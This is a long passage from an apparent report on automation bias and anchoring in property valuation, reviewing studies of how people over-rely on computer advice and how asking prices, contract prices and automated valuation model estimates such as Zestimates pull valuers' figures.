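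Three of the four studies concerned computer readings of heart traces. The fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated medication orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, so it was not much of a test of wrong advice. Excluding that study would barely change the totals, which would be 54% and 43%.

Goddard's evidence on causes was weaker, because most researchers had set out to measure something else and few reported how often their system was wrong. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017) found over-reliance even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check. Many researchers had believed that it happened only when people had several things to do at once. Later experiments have tested some of the suggested causes on professionals, and several of those causes now look less certain.

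### How hard the output is to check

When AI outputs are difficult to check, more errors will go uncorrected even if nobody is biased, because skipping an expensive check may be sensible. Suppose an AVM figure is badly wrong on one house in 50, and each uncorrected error costs a lender £10,000. A check that always caught the error would be worth £10,000 / 50 = £200 per house, so the lender should pay for it if it costs £50 but not if it costs £400.

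Some experiments fit this account. Goddard describes a study in which the software's false marks looked unlike anything a human observer would have picked out. Observers could easily disregard them, and the researchers found no automation bias. The specialists reading brain scans could also disregard the program's false marks fairly easily.

Easy checking does not by itself prevent over-reliance, however. Students in Skitka's flight task could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

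A complex task may still be easy to check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which task complexity had no effect on automation-bias errors, though the researchers had expected one. One possible reason is that a complicated patient makes a prescription harder to write without making a particular alert much harder to check. Similarly, valuing a hotel is difficult, but anyone can count the bedrooms to check the number in the software's record. Most of the evidence that difficult checking causes over-reliance comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

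### Competing work and time pressure

The best evidence about workload comes from the monitoring experiments, in which people did two tasks at once. Other kinds of workload have less consistent effects. Interruptions made no difference to automation-bias errors in the prescribing experiment. An interrupted doctor can return to the prescription later, whereas a pilot cannot stop steering. Goddard also found a study in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. Valuers rarely do two tasks at once, so the monitoring experiments may overstate how much a busy schedule affects them.

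A busy diary also brings time pressure, and the results on its effect conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Their own participants gave the program's figure slightly more weight when rushed.

The format of the advice could explain some of the conflict. A rushed person has a reason to accept a single number, because that is quicker than working one out, but may ignore long advice because it takes time to read and interpret. If so, time pressure would increase reliance on an AVM figure at the top of an instruction but reduce reliance on a ten-page summary from a language model. Nobody seems to have tested this on valuers.

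### A long run of correct outputs

Goddard's review includes several studies in which people monitored a system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. In another study, people monitored a system less well once they had become familiar with it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) infer in *What is Human in Judgment?* that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely, quoting Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But that difference may arise because people watch a system less when its performance is predictable, even if it is mediocre. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, the participants whose automated routine had constant reliability missed two-thirds of the failures as a group, although the routine was constantly poor for some of them.

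There is also little direct evidence that people become more careless with each correct answer. The life-support experiments showed no sign of it. After an early failure, though, people checked more for the rest of the session. An employer could therefore show new users some of an AVM's worst mistakes before they start, but a laboratory session cannot show whether the effect would last for months.

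### Years of experience and skill at the exact task

Goddard found that people with little experience of a task were more prone to automation bias but also gained most from good advice. Experienced users also made errors from automation bias, and in a study of medication software, older participants made more of them.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 doctors training in radiology. Half were in their first three years, and half were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed dedicated training in breast imaging. Each doctor read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was either sound or deliberately wrong.

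| Trainees | Right next step, sound estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 58 of 75 (77.3%) | 34 of 75 (45.3%) |
| Advanced | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 67 of 75 (89.3%) |

The early-stage trainees' accuracy fell most when the AI gave a cancer too low a risk estimate. They chose the right next step in 12 of 25 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was sound. The advanced trainees got 24 of 25 right with the wrong estimate and 22 of 25 with the sound one.

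As in the mammogram experiment, nobody worked unaided, so the early-stage trainees' fall in accuracy may overstate the harm from wrong advice. Their skill was also limited, since even with sound estimates they put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS category. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, which probably made them easier for the advanced trainees to reject. An error of 10 points might have misled both groups.

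The results of a study of autism diagnosis look even more dramatic, but they are much weaker evidence. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether they would refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real case files, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%.

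Those percentages represent four decisions by trainees, none of them right, and six by trained clinicians, four of them right. If training made no difference and six of the ten decisions were going to be wrong anyway, all four of the trainees' decisions would be wrong about one time in 14. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and trained clinicians in nine. Leroy and colleagues suggest that the trained clinicians relied too much on their own judgement, but a difference of two decisions could easily be chance.

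The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one file of that study stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Four of the six people who read this file with the software gave the wrong answer, as did three of the six who read it without. Again, the numbers are too small to show an effect of the software, but they show that people can miss decisive evidence in a file they have just read.

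These results make more sense if years in a profession are separated from skill at the specific task. The specialists who dismissed false marks on brain scans worked with such images routinely. Other qualified radiologists with general experience but less practice on those scans may have dismissed the marks less reliably. The study of breast-imaging trainees cannot separate the two influences, because the advanced trainees had both more years of experience and the specific training.

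Skill also protects people only if they look at the evidence. The airline pilots in Mosier's simulator and the NHS screening readers had the skill to catch the computer's errors but did not always apply it. A valuer with 25 years' experience of suburban houses might see at once that £460,000 is too much for a semi on a familiar road, but only if they compare it with recent sales. The same valuer may have no idea what a converted water tower is worth.

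### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then heard a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

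In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. On these figures, both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The figures for rejection are probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The reported total is 516, which seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it.

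A rough correction assumes that the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, or 258. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 of these as rejections. Cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, and at that rate about 199 of the 258 answers needed no change. Subtracting those leaves about 30 real rejections out of 59 opportunities. Cadets accepted wrong advice 20 times, out of about 199 rounds in which they would have started with the right answer. So they still rejected correct advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice, but the rates were perhaps 50% and 10%. Cadets may have been less accurate under the time limit than in practice, which would change both rates.

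The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in accepting wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Military training may explain the cadets' result, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't show that it does.

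Cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser's testing. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made little difference to them. Members of the public switched about equally often whatever they read about testing.

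### Confidence and trust

Goddard found more evidence on trust and self-confidence than on other personal factors. People relied on a computer more when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Doctors were also more likely to accept software's diagnostic advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists who felt more confident working alone relied less on the program later.

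Self-confidence can protect people from wrong advice, but it also makes them reject good advice. An overconfident valuer whose figure is £40,000 too high might ignore a correct AVM figure. Feeling confident after seeing advice also does not show that the advice is sound. Leroy and colleagues scored participants' confidence from 0 to 2, and it averaged 1.40 when the software's suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

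General attitudes to AI seem to predict little about over-reliance. The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, and Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between these scores and following wrong advice. The students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid but still over-relied on it.

Judging each piece of advice separately may matter more. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked the trainees to rate their confidence in every AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced trainees were more confident than early-stage trainees in sound estimates (a median rating of 5 versus 4) and far less confident in wrong ones (1 versus 3). A lender that screened valuers with a questionnaire about trust in AI would miss this difference.

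### Does long use weaken unaided skill?

If people need skill at the exact task to catch a computer's errors, long use of the computer could make them worse at catching them, because they get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

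Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the fall. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could not rule out differences between the patients or a trend unrelated to AI. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors lost skill permanently.

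Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. They worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
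|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group found significantly fewer polyps after using AI than before, but the data for the experienced doctors do not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

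Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to having AI, then recover once it has gone. A valuer who has an AVM figure for most houses but not all would be in the Polish doctors' position.

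The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian researchers did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so they would have missed any decline in how often doctors found them. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have depended on it.

The table brings together the evidence on each factor across the different fields.

| Factor | Effect on over-reliance | Strength of evidence |
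|---|---|---|
| Output that is hard to check | Probably increases it | Moderate, mostly from comparing different studies |
| Another task at the same moment | Increases missed failures | Strong in laboratory monitoring |
| Interruptions or a complex task | No consistent effect | Limited and mixed |
| Time pressure | Increases it in some studies and reduces it in others | Conflicting |
| A long run of correct outputs | May increase it | Weak for gradual build-up |
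| An early, visible failure | Reduces it | Moderate within a session, unknown over months |
| Years in the profession | Often reduces it, but not reliably | Mixed |
| Skill at the exact task | Reduces it if the person looks at the evidence | Moderate, from small studies |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | Reduces reliance on both good and bad advice | Moderate |
| Trust in the particular tool | Increases reliance on both good and bad advice | Moderate |
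| General trust in AI | No clear effect | Weak |
| Long use of the tool | May weaken the skill needed to catch errors | Weak, with conflicting studies |

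## How strongly does a number already seen pull a valuer's judgement?

Valuers often know a property's asking price, the price a buyer has agreed to pay, or the figure in an earlier valuation, and this was true long before software supplied estimates. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how such numbers affect valuers, and much of what we can infer about the effect of software estimates comes from that research.

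### Where judgement enters a valuation

To value a house from comparables, a valuer first chooses recent sales of similar properties nearby. The main mortgage buyers in the United States require at least three (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020, *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*). The valuer then adjusts each price for differences from the house being valued. If a comparable is 10 square metres larger and space in the area is worth £2,500 a square metre, the valuer subtracts £25,000. The adjusted prices rarely agree, so the valuer decides how much weight to give each one and settles on a single figure, a step called reconciliation.

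In the earlier example, a valuer saw a software estimate of £460,000 for a semi-detached house. Suppose two similar houses on the same road sold for £395,000 and £405,000, and a larger one with a new kitchen, half a mile away, sold for £470,000.

| The valuer's choices | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Use only the two sales on the same road | £400,000 |
| Add the third sale, less £25,000 for size and £10,000 for the kitchen, and weight all three equally | £412,000 |
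| Do the same, but take only £20,000 off the third sale | £417,000 |
| Also give the third sale half the total weight | £425,000 |

A valuer could defend any of these figures. Someone with £460,000 in mind needs to be only slightly generous at each step to end up £25,000 higher than the sales on the road suggest.

Experiments suggest that a known price begins to influence valuers when they choose comparables. Gallimore and Wolverton (1997), in *Price‐knowledge‐induced bias*, found that knowing a property's price could lead both American and British valuers to choose comparables that were not the best available, and could also affect their final figures. *Research bias in judgement bias studies* (Klamer, Bakker and Gruis, 2017), a review of 32 studies of valuers, reports an earlier study by Gallimore in which British valuers who knew the price searched significantly less for comparables. British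 valuers may also have had more discretion in choosing them. *The Influence of Clients on the behaviour of Appraisers and Valuers* notes that American standards of the late 1990s set out the comparable method explicitly, while British standards were less specific.

Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that a number influences people without their noticing by bringing to mind whatever fits it. They describe an experiment in which people considered whether Germany's average temperature was above or below a given figure. Those given a low figure were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", and those given a high one were quicker with words such as "sun". A valuer who has just read £460,000 may likewise think of the quiet road before the dated kitchen. In Chapman and Johnson's own experiments, anchoring weakened when they prompted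 people to consider features that did not fit the number. Prompting them to consider features that did fit made no difference, presumably because they were already doing so.

### Asking prices and earlier valuations

In the best-known property experiment, published in 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and estimate its value, and varied the listing price they saw. Both groups gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher, even though, as Chapman and Johnson point out, they had plenty of other information. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives the anchoring index as 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (2019), which also tested estate agents and students, found an index of 67% for the agents.

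Some of this influence was reasonable, because a seller's agent who knows the house has usually helped to set the listing price. But most of the agents seem to have been unaware of it. A column on interest.co.nz, which appears to describe the 1987 experiment, reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the non-experts said the listing price had not affected them. A valuer who is unaware of a number's influence can't correct for it or disclose it.

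The first results for valuers were less clear than those for estate agents. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked expert and apprentice appraisers (the American term for valuers) to value a vacant piece of industrial land in an area they knew. Some of them also saw an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert. Their estimates differed from the others' in the direction that anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, repeated the test with appraisers valuing property in an unfamiliar area, and found that the anonymous figure influenced them.

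Valuers may resist anchors in areas they know, since a valuer who knows local prices has less need of someone else's figure. But Diaz's experiment may have been too small to detect a modest pull, and a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two effects differ. A better test would give each valuer the same sort of figure for properties inside and outside their own area.

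Valuers can also be influenced by their own earlier figures. In an experiment reported in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis* (Diaz and Wolverton, 1998), appraisers from Atlanta valued an imaginary apartment project in Phoenix. Eight months later they updated their valuations to reflect changes in the market and the property, while a new group of Atlanta appraisers valued the project from scratch. The first group moved too little from their original figures. A valuer who revalues the same office block every year could easily do the same.

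Not every number has this effect. Klamer and colleagues describe an experiment in which official tax valuations did not significantly influence American commercial appraisers, even in unfamiliar areas. The appraisers may have thought tax valuations a poor guide to market value.

Klamer and colleagues also found weaknesses in this research as a whole. They classed 17 of the 32 studies they reviewed as studies of how valuers process information, including most of the anchoring experiments, and 11 of the 17 found a statistically significant bias. But ten of the 17 asked valuers to work in a place they did not know. This gives no participant an advantage, but clients usually hire valuers partly for their local knowledge. The evidence from familiar markets is limited and mixed. Much of the fieldwork took place in the United States between 1995 and 2004. Klamer and colleagues left out conference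 and working papers, so if journals prefer positive results, the true share of experiments that find a bias may be lower than 11 in 17.

### A recent test in Poland

The most detailed recent experiment is by Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*. They sent an online form to Polish property professionals, and 170 people replied, including valuers, estate agents and property managers. The form described a flat and its local market in the style of a sales advertisement and ended with a proposed price. Participants then gave their own figure.

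The researchers first showed five experts the description without a price. The experts' average estimate was PLN 217,000, and the researchers set the two proposed prices PLN 78,000 below and above it.

| | Low price shown | High price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90 | 80 |
| Proposed price | PLN 139,000 | PLN 295,000 |
| Average estimate | PLN 195,882 | PLN 267,508 |
| Median estimate | PLN 190,000 | PLN 252,750 |

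The anchoring index is therefore:

(267,508 − 195,882) / (295,000 − 139,000) = 71,626 / 156,000 = 0.46

A few very high estimates, up to PLN 550,000, raised the average in the second group. With medians instead of averages, the index is 0.40. Both index values are close to what Jacowitz and Kahneman found for general-knowledge questions.

If an index of 0.46 applied to the semi-detached house, raising the software estimate from £400,000 to £460,000 would add £27,600 to the average valuation. A real valuation would probably move less, because the Polish participants could not inspect the flat, compare it with individual sales or, without knowing where it was, use local knowledge. Kazak and colleagues say that the description allowed a simple calculation of value, but the proposed price was one of the few specific facts available. However, the agents in the 1987 experiment had toured the house,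 and their index was almost as high.

Only 77 of the 170 participants held a valuer's licence, and Kazak and colleagues give no separate index for them. Licensed valuers made up 54% of the group that saw the high price and 38% of the group that saw the low one. If they tend to give higher or lower figures than estate agents, some of the gap between the groups may be due to that difference rather than the anchor.

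Kazak and colleagues found no correlation between experience and valuation error, and conclude that experience did not affect susceptibility to the anchor. Their test can't show this, because it combined people who saw the low price with people who saw the high one and counted underestimates as negative errors. Suppose beginners miss by PLN 60,000 in the direction of whichever price they saw, and veterans by only PLN 10,000. The positive and negative errors would roughly cancel within each group, so beginners and veterans would both have an average error of about zero, even though the veterans resisted the anchor far better. The researchers could settle the question by calculating a separate index for each level of experience. They did notice that errors varied more among people with up to five years' experience, which would fit a stronger pull on beginners.

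### Appraisers who know the agreed price

When an American buyer applies for a mortgage, the lender gives the appraiser the sale contract, including the price. In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues analysed 6.5 million of these appraisals from 2013 to 2017, including those for loans that never went ahead. The appraised value was at or above the contract price in 92% of cases and exactly equal to it in 29%. By comparison, an AVM run by Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, valued 46% of the same homes below the contract price.

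Appraisers seem to treat a home's contract price as a minimum for their valuation. When the simple average of the adjusted comparables was below the contract price, appraisers gave enough extra weight to the more expensive ones to reach that price in 69% of cases. When the average was already at or above that price, they almost never weighted the comparables to produce a valuation below it. A negotiated price is good evidence of what a home is worth, but if appraisers treated it only as evidence, more of their valuations would fall slightly below it.

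Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, came closer to isolating the effect of the contract price. They found 8,533 repossessed homes that were each valued by two appraisers within six months, with no alterations in between. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer, when no contract price existed, and the second had the contract.

| Share at or above the contract price | First appraiser, without the price | Second appraiser, with the price |
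|---|---|---|
| Average price of the chosen comparables | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
| Final valuation | 45% | 93% |

The study's text gives 44% where its table gives 54%, but its chart implies 54%. On these figures, the gap between the two appraisers widened at every step, from 13 percentage points to 28 and then 48. The second appraisers also used fewer comparables, 3.8 on average against 6.4, and rated the same homes as in slightly better condition. After adjusting for changes in local prices, their valuations were 4.2% higher than the first appraisers'. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2% to 8.3%.

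These pairs show what happens in practice when an appraiser learns the price, but the two appraisers in each pair also had different clients. The first worked for Fannie Mae, which owned the home and was deciding how to market it. The second worked for a lender whose loan depended on the valuation.

When owners refinance a mortgage, there is no sale price, but they put their own estimate of the home's value on the application. The rules forbid anyone to pass this estimate on to the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little compared owners' estimates with appraisals for around 2 million applications and found that about 7.5% matched exactly. Their simulation showed that coincidence and rounding could not explain this. The rate also stayed about the same when they left out homes with a recent sale, which the owner and the appraiser might both have used as a guide. Some appraisers must therefore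 have learned the owner's estimate, presumably from the owner or the loan officer.

Anchoring usually pulls people only part of the way to a number, so an appraiser who matches the owner's estimate to the dollar has more likely decided that it is close enough than been anchored by it. The matches were also concentrated among certain appraisers, which suggests a working habit. The 7.5% excludes appraisers who moved only partway towards the owner's estimate, so the true number influenced could be larger.

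### Anchoring or client pressure?

Anchoring can happen even when nobody has a stake in the valuation, whereas client pressure requires someone who wants a particular result and a valuer who knows it. In an American home sale, the loan officer and estate agent both have reason to want a valuation that at least matches the contract price, because a lower one can delay or end the sale and put their income at risk. Before reforms in 2009, lenders could choose their appraisers directly, and some appraisers who reported low values lost work.

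Anchoring and client pressure should both make valuations cluster around the agreed price, but anchoring should pull a valuation down as readily as up, whereas pressure works only in the direction the client wants. In the Polish experiment nobody had a stake in the answer, and participants who saw the low price gave estimates about 10% below the five experts' average. So anchoring occurs without pressure, at least when the valuation is based on a short description.

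Evidence from real appraisals suggests that pressure matters too. Diaz and Hansz (2010), in *A taxonomic field investigation in to induced bias*, compared American appraisals with a group in which they expected no bias. Appraisers with no incentive to over-value produced similar results to that group, while those with an incentive did not. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined properties that the same appraiser had described in more than one report. When the contract price was higher than an AVM's estimate, some appraisers played down a comparable's features, which justifies a higher value for the house being bought. The researchers regard this pattern as evidence of intent, although anchoring might affect how an appraiser judges a view or a kitchen.

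Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers were only slightly more obliging to the people who gave them the most work. When the comparables pointed to a value below the contract price, appraisers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reach the contract price if the lender, loan officer and estate agent were all the ones they worked with most. They were 3.3 points less likely to reach it when an independent company managed the appraisal. Either personal relationships add little pressure, or appraisers feel much the same pressure in every sale.

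The two causes may also be hard to separate within one person. *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment* (Hansz, 2004) reports an experiment in which American appraisers received identical valuation problems, but those told about a pending mortgage gave different values from those who were not. Hansz suggests that anchoring can become a routine response to clients' concerns. An appraiser who learns over several years that matching the price avoids arguments may eventually do it without thinking about the client.

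It is unclear how much of this applies in Britain. Klamer and colleagues report that negative feedback from clients led American appraisers to see their job more as confirming a price, but a similar study of British valuers found no significant effect. This may be because British valuers have a wider mix of clients and so depend less on any one of them. However, they also commonly discuss draft valuations with clients, who can then object before the figure is final.

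Pressure on valuers may not always favour a high value. If valuers stay close to a lender's software estimate to avoid questions, their valuations will look the same as if they had anchored on it.

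## What happens when the number comes from a valuation model?

Valuers have better reason to give weight to an automated valuation model's estimate than to an asking price or contract price. The estimate doesn't come from someone who wants the sale to go through, and for an ordinary house it is often close to what a buyer eventually pays. But the estimate for a badly recorded or unusual house looks just as precise.

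### How an AVM produces a value

The simplest AVMs are short formulas. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses one built from sales of flats on New York's Upper West Side. It adds $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a fixed amount. The formula explained 82% of the variation in prices, although few buyers would pay $350,000 for a bathroom alone. Flats with more bathrooms are presumably better in other ways too, and the $350,000 would include the value of those other advantages.

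Commercial AVMs use much more data. The American property website Zillow publishes estimates, called Zestimates, for more than 120 million homes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, they come from a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Its inputs include each home's size, location, number of rooms, tax assessments and past sales, as well as seasonal changes in demand. If the home is for sale, they also include the listing price. Where a neighbourhood has had few sales, the program uses sales from similar neighbourhoods, in an area that can be as large as a county.

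Many AVMs also give a range or a confidence rating. To produce one, developers can hold back some past sales, have the program estimate their prices, and compare the estimates with the actual prices. If the estimates for one kind of home are usually within 7%, the range for a home of that kind might be 7% either side of the estimate. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) shows a Zestimate of $384,000 with a range of that width.

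A range of this kind can't allow for a fact that is missing from one home's record. Suppose a street has 30 identical terraced houses, many of which have sold recently, and the owner of one has converted the loft without anyone recording it. The AVM will report high confidence for all 30, but its estimate for the converted house will be too low.

### Accuracy and typical failures

Zillow's figures from November 2026 give a median error of 1.80% for homes on the market and 7.21% for other homes, so half of the estimates in each group were further out than that. An error of 7.21% on a $400,000 home is nearly $29,000. The error is smaller for homes on the market because the software already has the listing price, which is usually a good guide to the sale price. A valuer working on a remortgage, where there is no listing, should expect errors closer to the larger figure. *Does Human-algorithm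 Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) gives Zillow's figures for March 2022 as 1.9% and 6.9%. The estimates for unlisted homes have therefore not become more accurate since then, although a harder market to predict could have hidden some improvement.

A median error also gives little indication of how often large errors occur. In San Francisco, the sale price differed from Zillow's last estimate by more than 10% for 7.6% of listed homes, and by more than 20% for 1.2%. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%. British AVMs use different records, so these percentages don't apply directly to them.

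Many large errors probably come from facts that nobody recorded. Zillow warns that its estimates do not reflect unreported extensions and renovations. RICS notes that AVMs typically don't account for a property's condition or specific features. A valuer who visits the house can see an unrecorded extension that makes the estimate too low, or unrecorded damp that makes it too high.

Public records can also be wrong or hard to match. *How AI can improve automated processes in valuation* (Aylott, 2024) describes incomplete planning records, out-of-date energy certificates, and British buildings that appear as "1 High Street" in one database and "High Street House" in another. Software that fails to match the two addresses could miss a planning permission that adds value.

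Other errors arise because there is too little comparable evidence. Zillow says its estimates are less accurate in neighbourhoods with few recent sales and for unusual homes, such as luxury houses with custom features. RICS says commercial property is harder still because data are less widely available and the valuation is more complex. Valuers also find these properties difficult, so they may be most tempted to use an AVM figure for the properties where it is least reliable.

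Some of an AVM's measured error comes from the sale prices it is compared with. *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark*, a 2026 study of house sales in Auckland, found that the gap between AVM estimates and sale prices varied with the buyers' gender, while the gap between AVM estimates and the council's valuations did not. The study argues that a sale price partly reflects who the buyer is, which neither software nor a valuer could have known beforehand.

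### Less spread between valuers

Very few researchers have tested how valuers work with AI. Müller and Lausberg (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in real estate valuation*, asked 28 participants to value a flat using either an AI-supported tool or a conventional Excel spreadsheet. Those with the AI tool took significantly less time and their valuations differed less from one another, but accuracy was largely unchanged.

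The smaller spread could mean the tool improved the participants' method. If it helps everyone find the same good comparables and adjust them consistently, fewer valuations will be off because of a slip or an odd choice. But the smaller spread could also mean everyone anchored on the same suggestion, in which case the valuers would agree more without having better evidence.

How to read the unchanged accuracy depends on what accuracy means. If it means how far the group's average is from the true value, the same accuracy with less spread is a clear improvement, because a client who hires one valuer is less likely to get an extreme figure. If it means how far individual valuations are from the true value, the result is less welcome, because:

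average squared error = (error of the group's average)² + (spread around that average)²

Suppose valuers with a spreadsheet are 4% too high on average, with a spread of 10%. Their typical error is √(16 + 100), or 10.8%. If an AI tool halves the spread to 5% but the typical error stays at 10.8%, the group's average must be about 9.5% out. Most of the error would then be shared by all the valuers, so a lender who ordered a second valuation as a check would probably get the same mistake twice.

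The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had only 28 people and one flat. A larger experiment could give some valuers a tool with a planted error and others a spreadsheet. If the valuers with the tool agreed closely on a wrong value, while the others' valuations were spread around the right one, the shared anchor would be the better explanation.

No published experiment appears to have shown practising valuers a deliberately wrong AVM figure together with evidence against it. The anchoring index of 0.46 from Poland measured the effect of a proposed price in an advertisement, not of a figure from software. The lack of experiments may be partly because the tools are new to the profession. IPF, a British property investment body, describes AI's adoption in valuation as cautious so far.

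### An overpriced flat

The closest substitute for such an experiment comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who tested 3,800 members of the public. In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats. About a fifth worked without a model, and the rest saw the estimate from a model like the bathroom formula. Everyone practised on 10 flats, learning the actual price of each, and then estimated 12 more.

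The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its estimates for both were much too high. Participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, so they could have noticed the problem.

On the ten ordinary flats, people with the model were more accurate than people without it, though they would have done better still by adopting its estimates. On the real flat with two bathrooms, people with the model corrected some of its error but were less accurate than people who had never seen its estimate. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. These comparisons isolate the harm from wrong advice better than the mammogram and GPT-4o experiments, because one group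 had no advice.

Showing people how the model worked made the harm worse. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to its estimate for the invented flat and made larger errors on the real one. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. People followed the estimates just as closely whether the researchers attributed them to a model or to a human expert.

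Practising valuers would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, but they might react less strongly to a worn-out boiler or a wrong floor area in a database. A study of valuers could borrow its design from *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), in which people priced houses with help from a model that lacked three facts they could see: the number of bathrooms, the type of heating, and the quality of materials and finish.

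In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), lay participants chose whether to follow an AI's house price or give their own, and they tended to make larger errors when they gave their own. Valuers have comparables and an inspection, so departing from the software is less likely to make their valuation worse, and following it when it is wrong can mean discarding a more accurate figure of their own.

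### How Zestimates affect house prices

There is much more evidence about owners and buyers. Fu and colleagues recorded Zestimates, listing prices and sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from 2019 to 2021. An attractive house will have both a high Zestimate and a high price, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence that the estimate affects the price. The researchers therefore used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which suddenly altered the estimates although the houses were the same.

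A 1% higher Zestimate led owners to list their homes for 0.73% more. In the weeks closest to the changes, where the method is most reliable, the effect was 0.58%. If the Zestimate for a $400,000 home were $20,000 too high, the owner would ask about $15,000 more at the first rate and about $12,000 more at the second. Zillow nevertheless maintains that the Zestimate "does not set or influence a home's list price".

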